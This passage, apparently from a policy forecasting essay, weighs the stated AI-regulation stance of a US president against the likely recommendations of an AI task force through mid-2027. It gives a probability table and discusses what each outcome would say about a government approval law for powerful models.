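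Trump's position is clearer than any other convener's in this section. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Earlier that month he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). He is also willing to intervene without new laws. Tucker and colleagues noted that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

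So the least welcome advice would be to pass a law requiring companies to get government approval before they train or release their most powerful models. A vice president and a cabinet secretary are unlikely to recommend that in public against the president's wishes, and Trump can dismiss both Clayton and Bessent. Officials who disagree will usually say so privately or resign.

The following forecast takes Trump's position as he stated it in November 2026 and covers the period to 30 June 2027.

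| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The Force publishes no written recommendations | 50% |
| It recommends only voluntary measures or the use of existing powers | 28% |
| It recommends lighter legal duties, such as reporting incidents | 17% |
| It recommends a law requiring government approval | 5% |

These numbers are judgements, and the 50% is the least certain because the administration has announced no deadline. If the Force publishes recommendations, the table gives a 10% chance that they include an approval law. That chance would rise quickly after another serious AI incident. It would also rise if Trump changed his mind before the Force reported, but then the recommendation would only confirm his new position, so anyone scoring the forecast should check what he said in the weeks before publication.

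If the Force recommends against an approval law, that will be very weak evidence that such a law is a bad idea. Readers might learn more from the submissions of the groups it consults, if it publishes them. A recommendation in favour of the law would be much stronger evidence, like the rare no from Calvert's friendly adviser.
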